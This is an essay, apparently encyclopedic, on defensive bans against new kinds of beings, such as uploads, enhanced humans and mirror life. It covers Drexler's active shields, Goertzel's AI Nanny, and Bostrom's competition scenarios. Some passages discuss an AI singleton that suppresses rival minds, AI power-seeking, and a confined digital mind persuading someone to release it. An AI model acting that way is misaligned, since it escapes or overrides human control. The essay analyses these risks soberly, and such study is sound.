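# Defensive prohibitions on novel kinds of minds, bodies and species

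## What is a defensive shield, and what would it mean for one to ban a kind of being?

An active shield is an automated defence that watches for dangerous technology and acts against it, somewhat as an immune system acts against germs. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed the idea in 1986 as protection against machines that could copy themselves without limit. Any such shield needs a description of what counts as a threat. The description could cover devices or acts, such as a runaway machine or a missile launch, but it could also cover whole kinds of beings, such as minds that run on computers or people who have altered themselves far beyond the present human range. A ban on a kind of being is a defensive prohibition when its supporters justify it by the danger they think that kind poses.

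Nobody has built a shield of the sort Drexler had in mind, and present laws and proposals are only partial analogues. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed the closest one, an "AI Nanny", which is an artificial intelligence that would watch over humanity and hold back dangerous technologies. Biologists have called for a halt to work towards mirror life, whose molecules would be mirror images of the natural ones, and some American states have passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence. These appeals and laws rely on courts, funders and laboratories rather than an automated enforcer.

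### Drexler's active shield

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described assemblers, molecular machines that would build objects by placing atoms as a program directs. An assembler that can build another assembler is a replicator, and its copies can also copy themselves. Drexler thought engineers could easily make replicators harmless, but he worried about theft, abuse and inventors outside anyone's control. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle quote the passage that made the danger famous, in which tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days. This is popularly called "gray goo", though Freitas and Merkle prefer "global ecophagy", the eating of the global environment.

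Drexler considered a range of passive defences. Engineers could keep replicators behind several walls or in laboratories in space. They could build in counters that stop the copying after a fixed number of rounds, or make replicators depend on a synthetic "vitamin" not found in nature. Whoever built the first assemblers could destroy the records of how they did it. Drexler recommended all of these measures, but only to buy time, because he expected somebody else to build assemblers eventually. He also expected the attack to be easier to design than the remedy, "just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system". A single breach can be enough to defeat a wall, and Drexler called such defences "brittle".

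Drexler also thought poorly of bans on research. A treaty can define nuclear weapons because they need certain isotopes of rare metals. But biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, and ordinary computing leads to artificial intelligence in the same way, so "no line defines a natural stopping point". Inspectors would have to find microscopic machines and intangible software. He thought only universal policing on a totalitarian scale could stop independent work for good, and that such policing by anything like a modern government would be about as dangerous as what it was meant to prevent. This is a problem for anyone who wants a shield to enforce a defensive prohibition, because such a ban needs the kind of line that Drexler could not find, for instance between a computer program and a digital mind, or between a treated patient and a radically enhanced human.

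Instead, he wanted nanomachines that would fight dangerous replicators as white blood cells fight bacteria. He gave no blueprint and admitted that nobody could yet describe the threats or the shields accurately. His clearest account of how a shield would detect and respond to a threat describes a defence in space against nuclear missiles. The system would sense that about a thousand missiles had just gone up, assess the launch as an apparent first strike, and act by trying to destroy them. If it fired only at massive flights of missiles, no one could use it to attack or to blockade space. Its builders could make it unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's, and no general would command it from day to day. A shield against dangerous beings would use a list of banned kinds, if anyone wrote one, in the assessment step.

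Drexler designed his shields to stop replicators. He did not propose banning a kind of being, and he said that the shields must help secure "a future with room for diversity". To find designs, he proposed that engineers, hobbyists and automated systems pit threats against shields inside tiny sealed laboratories, then test the best shields in Earthlike environments in space. His confidence that the defence would win rested partly on a head start. If automated engineering systems worked a million times faster than people, and the shield's builders had them for one year, they would gain a million years' worth of engineering. This head start depends on whether such systems appear and who has them first.

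### Where the immune-system comparison fails

The rest of his confidence came from biology. Cells have held off viruses, and bodies have held off bacteria, in a billion-year arms race, so defence against replicators is at least possible. In August 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked the Extropians list, a mailing list for people interested in radical technological change, whether anyone knew of work on the feasibility of active shields. Anders Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Hanson antiproliferation method?*, replied that immune systems do a fairly good job but consume a lot of energy. He added that animals evolved sex, despite its complications and other drawbacks, to improve their chances. He concluded that shields were feasible but unlikely to be perfect.

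Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, was less comfortable with the idea. The word "shield" suggested to him a spherical wall, and blowing a hole in a wall might be much easier than rebuilding it. An attacker could then send machines into an undefended interior. If the shield instead permeated everything, as an immune system does, he saw two open problems. First, the attacking machines would be designed, unlike natural parasites, although the defence would be designed too, which might even things out. Second, an attacker might introduce chemical reactions that no living thing has met before. Drexler had partly anticipated the first problem, since he wrote that shields must cope with whatever intelligent opponents could build. The second is harder to answer by analogy with immune systems, because their long record of success is against biological enemies.

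Six days later, a post in the same thread made the chemical worry more specific. In *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, The Low Golden Willow (1997), who had been reading an immunology textbook, thought white blood cells could probably destroy a nanomachine that someone had swallowed, but doubted whether they would attack it. Human immune systems respond most strongly to foreign proteins, and a machine made of diamond contains none.

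Immune systems can also attack healthy tissue, as they do in autoimmune disease. A species can survive the resulting deaths, and natural selection improved immune systems through a great many losses, but a shield that made the same mistake could destroy our only biosphere. Drexler's tests in space would reduce the danger but not remove it, because testers can only include the harmless things they think of. The computer scientist Bill Joy, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, judged a nanoshield "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". They replied that an attack would succeed if there were no defensive systems. That is a fair reason to study defences, but it is little evidence that any particular shield would leave harmless beings alone.

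Another difference is that immune systems evolved against germs that were already killing their hosts, while the planners of the NanoShield defence programme had to imagine the threat. The Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, drew up the programme and announced a fund to carry it out in *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008). Its spokesman said the money would pay for a study by Freitas of whether the threat was physically possible, and would not go to "massive utility fog curtains or orbiting laser platforms" in the near future. Freitas explained in *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"* that the whole risk assumes assemblers would work reliably enough at room temperature, and he had preliminary evidence that they might not.

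By then Drexler himself had played down the original danger. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes a 2004 paper in which Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that productive nanofactories do not need free-living replicators, which leaves deliberate misuse as the main concern. The idea of the shield has outlasted this change in concern. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of an online book on technology and cooperation, is subtitled "Multipolar Active Shields". Allison Duettmann (2024), in *Gaming the Future*, published a simplified version of the book and linked it to d/acc, a movement that wants to speed up defensive technologies so that they arrive before dangerous ones. The chapter on shields describes helping more and more "valuing entities" to achieve what they value, and that term could include beings who are not human.

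### Four kinds of being

Gray goo has no interests, so it can't be treated unfairly. But some of the beings below might have moral status, meaning their interests would count for their own sake. Four kinds come up most often as possible targets of a defensive prohibition.

- A digital mind runs on computers. The standard example is an upload: a scan of one person's brain, detailed enough that software can reproduce its workings. No one has made a human upload.
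- A radically enhanced human is a person whose body or mind has changed well beyond the present human range. Marvin Minsky's foreword to *Engines of Creation* imagines tiny devices that travel through the capillaries, repair cells, reverse ageing and make the body faster or stronger. Someone who had lived with such devices for two centuries would qualify.
- A synthetic organism is a living thing that people design or build and that has no natural ancestor of the same kind. A mirror bacterium would be one.
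- A self-modifying agent can change its own abilities, goals or design. A modest early case is EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could revise its own rules of thumb. Drexler describes how Lenat and the program together evolved winning fleets for a naval war game.

These kinds overlap. An upload that edits its own memory is both a digital mind and a self-modifying agent, and since it began as a human person, it is arguably a radically enhanced human too. Under a legal code that allowed enhanced people but banned digital minds, whether the upload could exist would depend on how it was classified. The tools for building a shield might also fall into one of these kinds. Drexler wanted to develop shields by methods like Lenat's, with automated engineering systems doing much of the design. He thought those systems probably need not resemble persons, but a broad ban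 on self-modifying agents could still forbid them.

### Creation bans, status exclusions and removal

"Banning" a kind of being can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

A creation ban forbids anyone to bring a kind of being into existence. Freitas's 2006 essay quotes an early example, his own 2000 proposal for an immediate international moratorium on artificial life experiments in nonbiological hardware, where "artificial life" means replicators that forage on their own. Software simulations could continue, as necessary preparation. He also called for defences to be already in place, so the shield and the prohibition have long been proposed together. His model was ordinary product regulation, which is sensible for products because they have no stake in how they are classified. Societies leave kites alone, license aircraft and restrict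 missiles by treaty, and he expected them to sort nanotechnology in the same way.

A status exclusion lets a kind of being exist but denies it legal standing or rights. For example, a state could permit uploads but declare that no upload can own property, sue or object to deletion.

Removal means destroying or permanently shutting down beings that already exist, and it raises the gravest moral question. A successful creation ban leaves no banned being to suffer from it, except that a ban on enhancement affects a living person who wants to change. A status exclusion can do terrible harm to those it covers, but a later legislature can repeal it while they are still alive. If a removed being had moral status, someone has killed it for belonging to a kind, and nobody can undo that if the kind turns out to be harmless. Milder versions may be possible for digital minds, since an operator could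 pause an upload and keep the file. Whether that is closer to prison or to death depends on whether anyone ever restarts the upload.

If a shield enforces a ban on creating a kind of being, then each time somebody evades the ban, the shield has to remove what they made. Drexler's nanomachines, for example, would attack replicators that had already got loose, as white blood cells attack bacteria already in the blood. Removing a mirror microbe is hardly troubling, but removing an upload means destroying a mind for an offence its maker committed. Some moral philosophers hold that self-defence can justify force even against a blameless person, but the usual argument requires some reason to think that this particular person is about to cause harm. Membership of a feared kind is weak evidence of that, unless nearly everything of the kind is dangerous.

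### Kind-based and conduct-based rules

A kind-based rule applies because of what a being is, meaning its substrate (the material it runs on), its ancestry or its design. "No mind may run on a computer" is a kind-based rule, and it would cover both gentle and murderous uploads. A conduct-based rule applies because of what a being does or is measurably able to do. Drexler's missile defence follows a conduct-based rule because it responds to a mass launch and can do so regardless of who launched the missiles.

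Real proposals tend to define what they ban partly by kind and partly by ability or conduct. Freitas's moratorium covers machines that can forage and replicate on their own, which is a measurable ability, but only if they are made of nonbiological hardware, which is a matter of kind. He left out purely biological versions because existing guidelines already covered them, so the distinction reflects the scope of other regulations more than any difference in danger. Phoenix and Drexler wanted to prohibit "anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine", a phrase that combines conduct ("dangerous") with kind ("resembling").

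Drexler's two pictures of a shield also suggest different kinds of rule. The missile defence responds to an event, while the white blood cell, at least as the Low Golden Willow described it, responds to the chemical make-up of what it meets. It can therefore miss a dangerous machine made of a material it doesn't recognise, or attack a harmless protein. A designer who takes the immune system as a model may end up with kind-based rules without meaning to. Such rules do have an advantage, because a conduct-based rule requires conduct to observe or an ability to measure, and a replicator that could do its damage in days may leave the observer little time.

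## Why might a shield treat an unfamiliar kind of being as a threat by default?

A shield that responds only after an unfamiliar being acts may respond too late. Its designers therefore have a reason to make it treat such beings as threats by default, barring any unfamiliar kind until someone shows that it is safe. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Michael Bess (2020) takes this position on machines with at least human-level intelligence. He argues that humankind should not build them unless they "can be shown to be reliably stable and obedient". He wants people to keep postponing such machines until someone can guarantee their safety, but he doubts that they will, because the machines would give their makers immense power.

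Most free adults would fail a test of obedience, and so would a peaceful upload that wanted to run its own life. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred a different default for engineered nanoparticles, a simpler novelty. He said that nobody could call all of them safe in advance, but that it would also be wrong to consider them necessarily unsafe.

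A shield's designers could share Kurzweil's attitude and still end up with Bess's default if they gave the shield a list of permitted kinds, relied on warning signs that most new beings show, or told it to protect itself.

### Lists of permitted kinds

A shield's designer can block only what is listed as dangerous or admit only what is listed as safe. Defences against computer viruses mostly began by listing dangers. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* (Kurzweil, 2006) describes how they grew as people responded to each new virus and added rules of thumb for early detection. This approach works when society can survive the first specimen of each new threat, and Kurzweil notes that software viruses have mostly been a nuisance.

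He thought self-replicating nanomachines could be much worse. In one scenario, they spread around the world for several weeks while using only one in every thousand trillion of the carbon atoms in living things. Then they all start copying themselves where they are. About fifty doublings would destroy the biosphere. If each doubling took 100 seconds, that would take roughly ninety minutes, which is too little time to study the attack and update the list of threats.

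A list of safe kinds avoids this problem because its writers only need to know about things that already exist, such as ordinary bacteria, plants, animals and people. A mirror bacterium or an upload would not be on the list, so the shield would stop it even if nobody had judged it dangerous. Adding it later would require evidence that it is safe, and the best evidence would come from studying specimens that the shield prevents anyone from making. Sealed laboratories might solve this for microbes. Testing a digital mind in one would be harder, because it might persuade someone to release it and because confining it might wrong it.

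### Warning signs that new beings share

Designers could instead look for features that make a being dangerous. Joy (2000), in *Wired*, thought the power of destructive self-replication was the main reason to worry about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Kurzweil wanted a nanotechnology immune system to deal with any potentially dangerous replication, even at very low concentrations. This is understandable given his ninety-minute scenario, but the system would act against a being for what it could do, before it had done any harm.

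However, Kurzweil did not think that replication was always dangerous. The Foresight Institute had proposed that nanotechnologists give up making physical things that can replicate in a natural environment. He supported this guideline with two exceptions, for probes sent to other planetary systems and for the immune system itself. Freitas thought the second exception unnecessary, since factories that couldn't replicate could make enough defenders. In another piece from the same year, Kurzweil (2006) accepted that this would work at first, but expected a static defence to fail eventually against more intelligent nanomachines. If he is right, the shield would need the ability to replicate, which it treats as a warning sign in others.

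Another warning sign is a mind whose workings are poorly understood. Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, thought it might be hard to give reliable goals to an AI that closely copied the human brain if its designers had only a weak understanding of how it worked. An upload would be opaque in the same way, even if the person it came from was kind and trustworthy. The sociologist James Hughes (2007), in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, expected machine minds to be stranger still. He had owned a gecko for ten years and never felt that he had communicated with it, even though it was a fellow animal.

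Hughes also worried about self-modification, because a machine could edit its own motives. Superior ability is a fourth sign because, as Kurzweil writes, greater intelligence will always find a way around the measures of a lesser one.

An upload might show all of these signs on its first day. It could copy itself and edit its own memory, it might think faster than its makers, and nobody could fully read its workings. But ordinary people show similar signs when they have children, keep their thoughts to themselves, learn new skills or outwit the police, so a designer who wanted the shield to leave them alone would have to exempt humans. The rule would then appear to be about abilities but would in practice depend on what a being is.

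Hughes's own proposal shows how this can happen. He wanted governments and security firms to build detectors and countermeasures for "self-willed machine intelligence", modelled on the networks that respond to computer viruses. Hughes knew that having a will of one's own isn't a crime. In the same talk he proposed that machine minds able to understand and obey the obligations of a democracy should be able to own property and vote. They would need a licence to use abilities as dangerous as a car or a weapon, and accountable governments would keep control of anything more dangerous. He also described the Storm Worm, malicious software that had reportedly taken over as many as two million computers and counterattacked researchers who tried to examine it. A defence could respond to that behaviour whether or not the software had a will, so it is unclear why his detectors should need a broader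 target.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel's AI Nanny is the most useful specification for seeing how an instruction to protect the shield could work. He wanted it to delay the Singularity, a time when machines far more intelligent than people would transform the world, until people understood how to make it go well. The Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots, which would make it what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making power at the highest level. Goertzel's sketch gives it these goals:

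- a strong inhibition against changing its preprogrammed goals;
- a strong inhibition against changing its general intelligence quickly;
- a mandate to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of common resources such as food, water and housing;
- a mandate to stop the development of technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals;
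- a strong inhibition against doing things whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose, if they knew about them in advance;
- a mandate to be open-minded when intelligent, thoughtful humans suggest that it may be misinterpreting its goals.

Nothing here mentions digital minds or enhanced humans. But suppose some engineers plan to make an upload more capable than the Nanny. The Nanny has to keep control of its robots and surveillance to abolish disease and scarcity in the way Goertzel imagines. The upload might be able to take that control, and a less capable mind would struggle to verify whether the upload would want to. The upload's existence would therefore threaten the Nanny's ability to pursue its other goals, giving the Nanny a mandate to stop the engineers even without evidence that the upload was hostile.

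Goertzel seems to accept this. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replied that this applied mainly to systems competing with rough equals. The Nanny would have no equals, because one of its goals would be to prevent any from emerging for 200 years. When someone asked how the Nanny would recognise and stop a technology smarter than itself, he compared it to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps.

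The Nanny's inhibition against rapid self-improvement makes the problem worse. Since the Nanny couldn't improve quickly to stay ahead of a rival, it would have to keep everyone else's abilities below a nearly fixed limit. That limit is high, and an upload of ordinary ability might be welcome. But an upload that could improve itself might pass the limit before the Nanny could react, so a cautious Nanny would probably stop such beings well short of it.

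The prohibition is also in tension with the duty to hand over control. Somebody has to develop the more intelligent successor, and until the handover it is the kind of technology that threatens the Nanny's position. Goertzel could write an exception for an approved successor, but much would then depend on who approves it. The inhibition against unpopular actions helps a little, but it gives weight to human opinions, so it would not protect uploads if most humans fear them.

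One premise of Goertzel's argument is that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable. After the Nanny period, he hoped there would be several copies of himself, some much as he was in 2011 and others merging with powerful AI minds. Anyone else who wanted the same could have it, and people who preferred to remain "legacy humans" could do so. He admitted that the figure of 200 years was somewhat arbitrary, and he thought that if nobody had solved the hard problems by then, one obvious option was to launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. The abstract of *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) also allows for a Nanny that holds off the Singularity "eternally". A default meant to be temporary could therefore last indefinitely, which is one way value lock-in could happen.

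### What if the Nanny misreads its goals?

Critics asked Goertzel how anyone could specify the Nanny's goals precisely, and what would happen if it came to interpret them in unintended ways. He called this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". He pointed to the Nanny's duty to be open-minded, but conceded that it might misinterpret that duty too. He said people should get a feel for how it behaved before giving it too much power, and should compare its risks with those of the alternatives. He answered only "Oops" to the worry that somebody might discover a fatal flaw just after launch, when it would be too late to undo the mistake.

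If the likely alternative is catastrophe, a Nanny that sometimes misreads its goals could still be the better choice. But the word "threaten" is unusually easy to read too broadly. A school, or a new medicine that doubled people's intelligence, might threaten the Nanny's position in the long run. The open-mindedness clause also only requires the Nanny to listen to humans. The Nanny might not let uploads exist at all, and an upload that did exist would need a human to argue on its behalf that the Nanny had misjudged uploads.

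Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a more basic objection, according to the online encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*. They suggested that making a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making a Friendly AI, a superhuman AI that reliably keeps goals favourable to humans. Goertzel had already rejected a stronger claim, that the Nanny would be harder to build. He argued that only the Friendly AI would have to keep its goals while radically rewriting itself. That difference makes it easier to keep the Nanny's goals fixed but doesn't help with choosing the right ones, so a Nanny that started with an overbroad idea of what threatens it would keep that idea.

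### When does a ban minimise expected loss?

Whether a default ban makes sense depends on the chance that a new kind is dangerous and on the cost of each sort of mistake. Here is a simple illustration, with invented numbers. Let p be the probability that the kind is dangerous. Let D be the loss if the shield admits a dangerous kind, and V the loss if it bars a harmless one. Admitting the kind has an expected loss of p × D. Barring it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × V. The ban is better when

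p × D > (1 − p) × V, which rearranges to p > V / (V + D).

| Loss from barring a harmless kind (V) | Loss from admitting a dangerous kind (D) | A ban is better when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1% |
| equal to D | equal to V | 50% |
| 0 | anything above 0 | 0%, so any risk suffices |

The formula assumes that the ban works, that both losses fit on one scale, and that there is no third option, such as admitting a few specimens under supervision. When those assumptions hold, it explains why fear of catastrophe is such a strong motive for prohibition. Joy mentions that before the first atomic test in 1945, a calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, although the physicist Edward Teller later ruled out the danger. At those odds, the rule would have forbidden the test if destroying the world was more than about 333,000 times as bad as cancelling it, as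 most people would surely say it was.

Designers can too easily set V near zero for beings who don't exist yet. Such beings can't vote, sue or write to a newspaper, and no family will miss them. Philosophers also disagree about whether failing to create someone is a loss to anybody. By contrast, Lonsdale (2010), in *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways*, points out that people usually want the foreign plants that border officials screen, for gardens or farms. Growers who lose a useful plant can complain and put a price on it.

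Some of the losses from a ban on new beings fall on people who are already alive, such as a dying person who might want to become an upload. Joy doubted that people who moved into machines would still be themselves or even human, and he warned against pursuing near immortality without considering the added risk of extinction. Anyone who accepts his first point will put V lower, but that point is a disputed claim about personal identity, not a finding about danger. A designer could build that judgment into a single number without anyone noticing. Goertzel makes V small in another way, by treating the ban as a delay. If people worked out how to make a Friendly AI after only twenty years, he said, they could wait out the other 180 under a Nanny that kept them alive and comfortable. This is reasonable if the delay does end and the people waiting survive it.

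### Why the danger is hard to estimate

The probability p is also hard to estimate, even for plants, where officials have centuries of cases. Lonsdale notes that harmful invasions depend on the environment and on chance as well as on the species, while screening systems look mostly at the species. It would be similarly hard to predict what an upload would do from its design alone, without knowing how many copies would run or what they could control. Lonsdale also found flaws in how people test the screening systems. Testers may leave out species they know too little about, and every wholly new kind of being a shield met would be such a case. Some plants spread for hundreds of years before becoming invasive, which favours caution because it means that even a long harmless record doesn't prove safety.

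A default ban makes it harder to correct a bad estimate of how likely a new kind is to be dangerous. If a shield admits a dangerous kind, the damage will eventually show that the estimate was too low. But if it bars a harmless kind, nothing happens, just as if it had barred a dangerous one, so its operators could wrongly believe for centuries that they had saved the world.

### Why most barred kinds could be harmless

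Even a very accurate test will raise many false alarms when real dangers are rare. Suppose people propose 10,000 new kinds of being and 1% of them, or 100, are dangerous. A test that detects 99% of the dangerous kinds and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones will catch 99 dangerous kinds and miss one, but it will also flag 495 of the 9,900 harmless kinds. The shield then bars 594 kinds, 83% of which are harmless. These numbers are invented too, but the effect is well known in medicine as the problem of prevalence, or the base rate. Lonsdale uses it to explain how weed screening systems can be impressively accurate while invasions remain very hard to predict.

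The chance that a flagged kind is dangerous depends heavily on how common dangerous kinds are. It would be 69% if one new kind in ten were dangerous, but about 2% if only one in a thousand were. *Quantifying uncertainty in predictions of invasiveness*, by Caley, Lonsdale and Pheloung, confirmed this dependence for the Australian weed screening system, whose original data contained an unusually high proportion of weeds. The review *Weed risk assessment* concludes that such systems are usually not accurate enough, given how rare weeds are among new plants, even after counting the costs and benefits of each decision. There is no base rate of danger for digital minds or radically enhanced humans.

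The shield can still be right to act on its alarms. In the example, a flagged kind has about a 17% chance of being dangerous. When D is 99 times V, barring a kind minimises expected loss if that chance is above 1%, so the shield should bar the flagged kind even though it is probably harmless. If D and V are equal, the threshold is 50% and the shield should let it in.

We can use the same numbers to compare the test with a ban on everything new. With V at 1 and D at 99, barring all 10,000 kinds would mean a loss of 9,900, because it would exclude every harmless one. Admitting them all would also mean a loss of 9,900. Using the test would reduce the loss to 594, with 495 from false alarms and 99 from the one dangerous kind it missed. The blanket ban is better only if D is more than 9,405 times V, because the harm from that one kind then exceeds the value of all the harmless kinds the test admits.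 So the case for threat by default depends on believing that one mistake could be ruinous, that no good test exists, or that the excluded beings hardly matter. Supporters of a blanket ban on mirror bacteria could plausibly believe all three, but the last is very hard to justify for uploads.

### Joy's objection and Kurzweil's answer

The false alarms discussed so far prevent a new being from coming into existence. Joy thought a false alarm could do much more harm. He wrote that nothing could prevent Drexler's shield from developing "autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere itself". He thought shields against robotics and genetic engineering would have similar difficulties, and that the side effects of developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop.

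Joy distrusted automated shields and proposed relinquishment instead, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous and the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He modelled this on the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that checking compliance would require inspection on an unprecedented scale and would meet strong resistance over privacy and freedom. Joy wanted humans to prevent much of what a shield might bar, including robots that could make evolved copies of themselves, so he was not defending new kinds of beings when he objected to shields.

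Kurzweil answered that nobody would choose to live without an immune system just because autoimmune diseases exist. Without one, a person would die within a few weeks unless kept in extreme isolation. He also thought a technological immune system would emerge whether or not anyone planned it, as defences against computer viruses had, so governments should invest in making a good one. He agreed with Drexler that Joy's alternative would take totalitarian control, and thought even this would probably fail, because it would drive the work underground and deprive responsible engineers of the tools to build defences.

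This is a good reply to the claim that a shield is never worth its risks. It is weaker support for building any particular shield, since a new one would lack the immune system's long history of trial and error. It also doesn't address who would be harmed by a shield's mistakes. In an autoimmune disease, the immune system harms the same patient it keeps alive. A shield could protect existing humans very well while its mistakes harmed only uploads or synthetic organisms, and the people it protected would then have little reason to repair it.

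Kurzweil did not think such a shield could deal with hostile AI. He saw no purely technical solution, because a greater intelligence would get around any defence that a lesser one had built. He thought the best hope was to foster liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge and diversity in the society that such minds would grow out of. He conceded that this was vague and certainly not foolproof.

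## What is the strongest case for keeping some kinds of minds from arising?

Most of the dangers discussed so far involve an attack or a seizure of power, but some kinds of minds might ruin the future without either. A shield designed to detect only violence would miss them. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) argues that competition between peaceful, productive minds could gradually eliminate everything we care about, even while technology and the economy kept improving.

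He did not claim that this will happen. He wanted to undermine what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution has produced ever more complex and worthwhile beings and that we can therefore trust it to keep doing so. Suppose life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began. Anyone able to consider the question would still live on one of the planets where life survived, and would see a long record of success behind them. Our record is therefore weak evidence that evolution tends towards good results. Even if past progress was bound to happen, it could still stop.

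### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom calls his first scenario the Mindless Outsourcers. Some people upload their minds and make many copies of themselves. Neuroscientists then learn to isolate parts of a mind, called modules, and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work better together, which creates pressure to standardise. An upload starts by hiring an arithmetic module when it has accounts to do, then hires one for language, and finally hires an "executive-module" to run its personal life. Uploads who prefer to do these things themselves, as some people prefer to knit their own cardigans, are less efficient and lose out over time. Eventually there may be no place for human-like minds, only for single modules and vast colonies of them, and perhaps none of these is conscious.

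Bostrom compares such colonies to corporations, which are very complex but valued by most people only for what they do for human beings. A world containing only these colonies could be rich and technologically advanced, but it would be "an uninhabited society", with nobody there to benefit.

He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans. He writes that whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon "seems to make no fundamental moral difference". For him, the catastrophe would be a world without conscious machines whose welfare matters. So his argument doesn't support a ban on digital minds as such. He could welcome a society of happy uploads, and would have reason to regret a society of biological humans who had lost consciousness or everything that makes life worth living.

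In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers may still be conscious, but humour, love, games, art, friendship and parenting become rare or disappear because they no longer help anyone compete. The fittest workers might spend all their time on drudgery aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

It is less clear that this second world would be so bad. Assadi suggests in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that competition could give digital minds more joy in their work, or more fear of underperforming. Most people would find a world of frightened workers horrible. But if they loved their work, Bostrom's verdict would depend on the view that a good life needs variety, friendship or play as well as enjoyment, and not everyone agrees.

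### How a small minority takes over

Bostrom uses the term eudaemonic agents for those who keep both consciousness and an interest in activities such as art and play. He gives no figures for how quickly others might displace them, but a simple calculation shows how little it takes. Suppose that a non-eudaemonic type makes up 1% of the population and grows 5% a year faster than everyone else. At first there is one of them for every 99 others. That ratio grows by a factor of 1.05 each year, so the two groups are equal after t years, where

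1.05^t = 99, which gives t = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94 years.

After about 188 years, the original majority is down to 1%. The table shows how the result changes with other starting points.

| Starting share | Yearly growth advantage | Years to reach half the population |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 94 |
| 0.01% | 5% | 189 |
| 1% | 1% | 462 |
| 1% | none | never |

Uploads could make this much faster. Bostrom thinks an upload population might double in days or less, since a copy needs no childhood. If the non-eudaemonic type doubled relative to the rest every week, it would grow from 1% to half of the population in under seven weeks.

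Bostrom distinguishes two ways a species can be outcompeted. Its rivals may take its resources until it dies out, as usually happens in nature. Or it may survive, perhaps without falling in number, while its share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. In the example above, if the number of eudaemonic agents grew by 2% a year, it would be more than six times as large after 94 years, even though their share had fallen from 99% to half.

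Bostrom thinks that even this would be a disaster, because the others would take up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. That follows only if good lives that never happen count as a great loss. People who care mainly about existing beings and their descendants may see little wrong with a sixfold increase. They would still have reason to worry about extinction, and Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could protect their property for ever against more efficient rivals.

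### Do fitness and value come apart?

The argument works only if the minds best at spreading are not the minds most worth having. In support of this, Bostrom first points out that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks constantly, but hardly any men do today, because people evolved to want sex and children rather than reproductive success in the abstract. People have also become richer because the economy has grown faster than the population. Both facts depend on tastes and bodies that evolution or technology could change.

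Pregnancy and childhood wouldn't limit how fast uploads could reproduce. A state that promised every upload a minimum income and allowed unlimited copying would soon go bankrupt. Settling space wouldn't solve this, because even expanding at the speed of light in every direction would increase resources only in proportion to the square of the time, while a population can grow exponentially. Unless someone restricted copying, average income would fall until uploads could no longer afford to copy themselves often and had little to spare for hobbies.

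One objection is that our ancestors danced and told jokes when they were poor, and peacocks grow enormous tails. Such displays can be advantageous because they are hard to fake, so they advertise health, skill or wealth. Bostrom accepts that this advantage might preserve some worthwhile activities, but he gives three reasons for doubt. Many displays exist to attract mates, and uploads may reproduce without sex. Auditors might inspect a mind directly, which could take fewer resources than judging it by its displays. And some displays are wasteful, such as the potlatch ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by publicly destroying their wealth.

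Assadi adds a historical case, arguing that farming replaced hunting and gathering through competition rather than choice. Farmers got more food from the same land, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. This is good evidence that competition can spread a way of life that makes people worse off. It is much weaker evidence for Bostrom's scenarios, because the farmers remained conscious and still had festivals, friends and children.

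Many modern societies are also free to make choices that put them at a competitive disadvantage. Assadi gives the example of countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer. He suspects this freedom may be temporary. Technology now changes so quickly that selection has little time to favour the institutions best suited to any one stage, but it could have more time if progress slowed.

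The prediction that consciousness would disappear is harder to support than the prediction that leisure would. It assumes that unconscious systems could do everything conscious minds do more efficiently, and nobody knows whether they can. If consciousness comes automatically with certain kinds of thinking, the outsourcers would be conscious. Outsourcing also might not go as far as Bostrom imagines. He concedes that a mathematics module might need to be tailored to a language module, and both to an executive module, in which case the most efficient combination could be roughly a human mind.

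A growth advantage also might not last. A type that is better at accounting may stop spreading once it has taken all the accounting work. Bostrom also doubts that a war over resources would pit all eudaemonic agents against everyone else. Advanced agents might be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance, and some eudaemonic agents could make a good deal with the winning side. He thinks we have no strong reason to believe that his scenarios are the default, or that they aren't. That uncertainty justifies studying them, but it doesn't show they are likely enough to justify barring anyone.

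### Why Bostrom rejects prevention as the main remedy

If competition did favor non-eudaemonic minds, the simplest response might seem to be to ban their creation. Bostrom thinks advanced societies could prevent random mutations quite well. They could check every copy of an upload against the original, encrypt the control systems of replicators so that any random change would break them, and scan embryos for unwanted genes.

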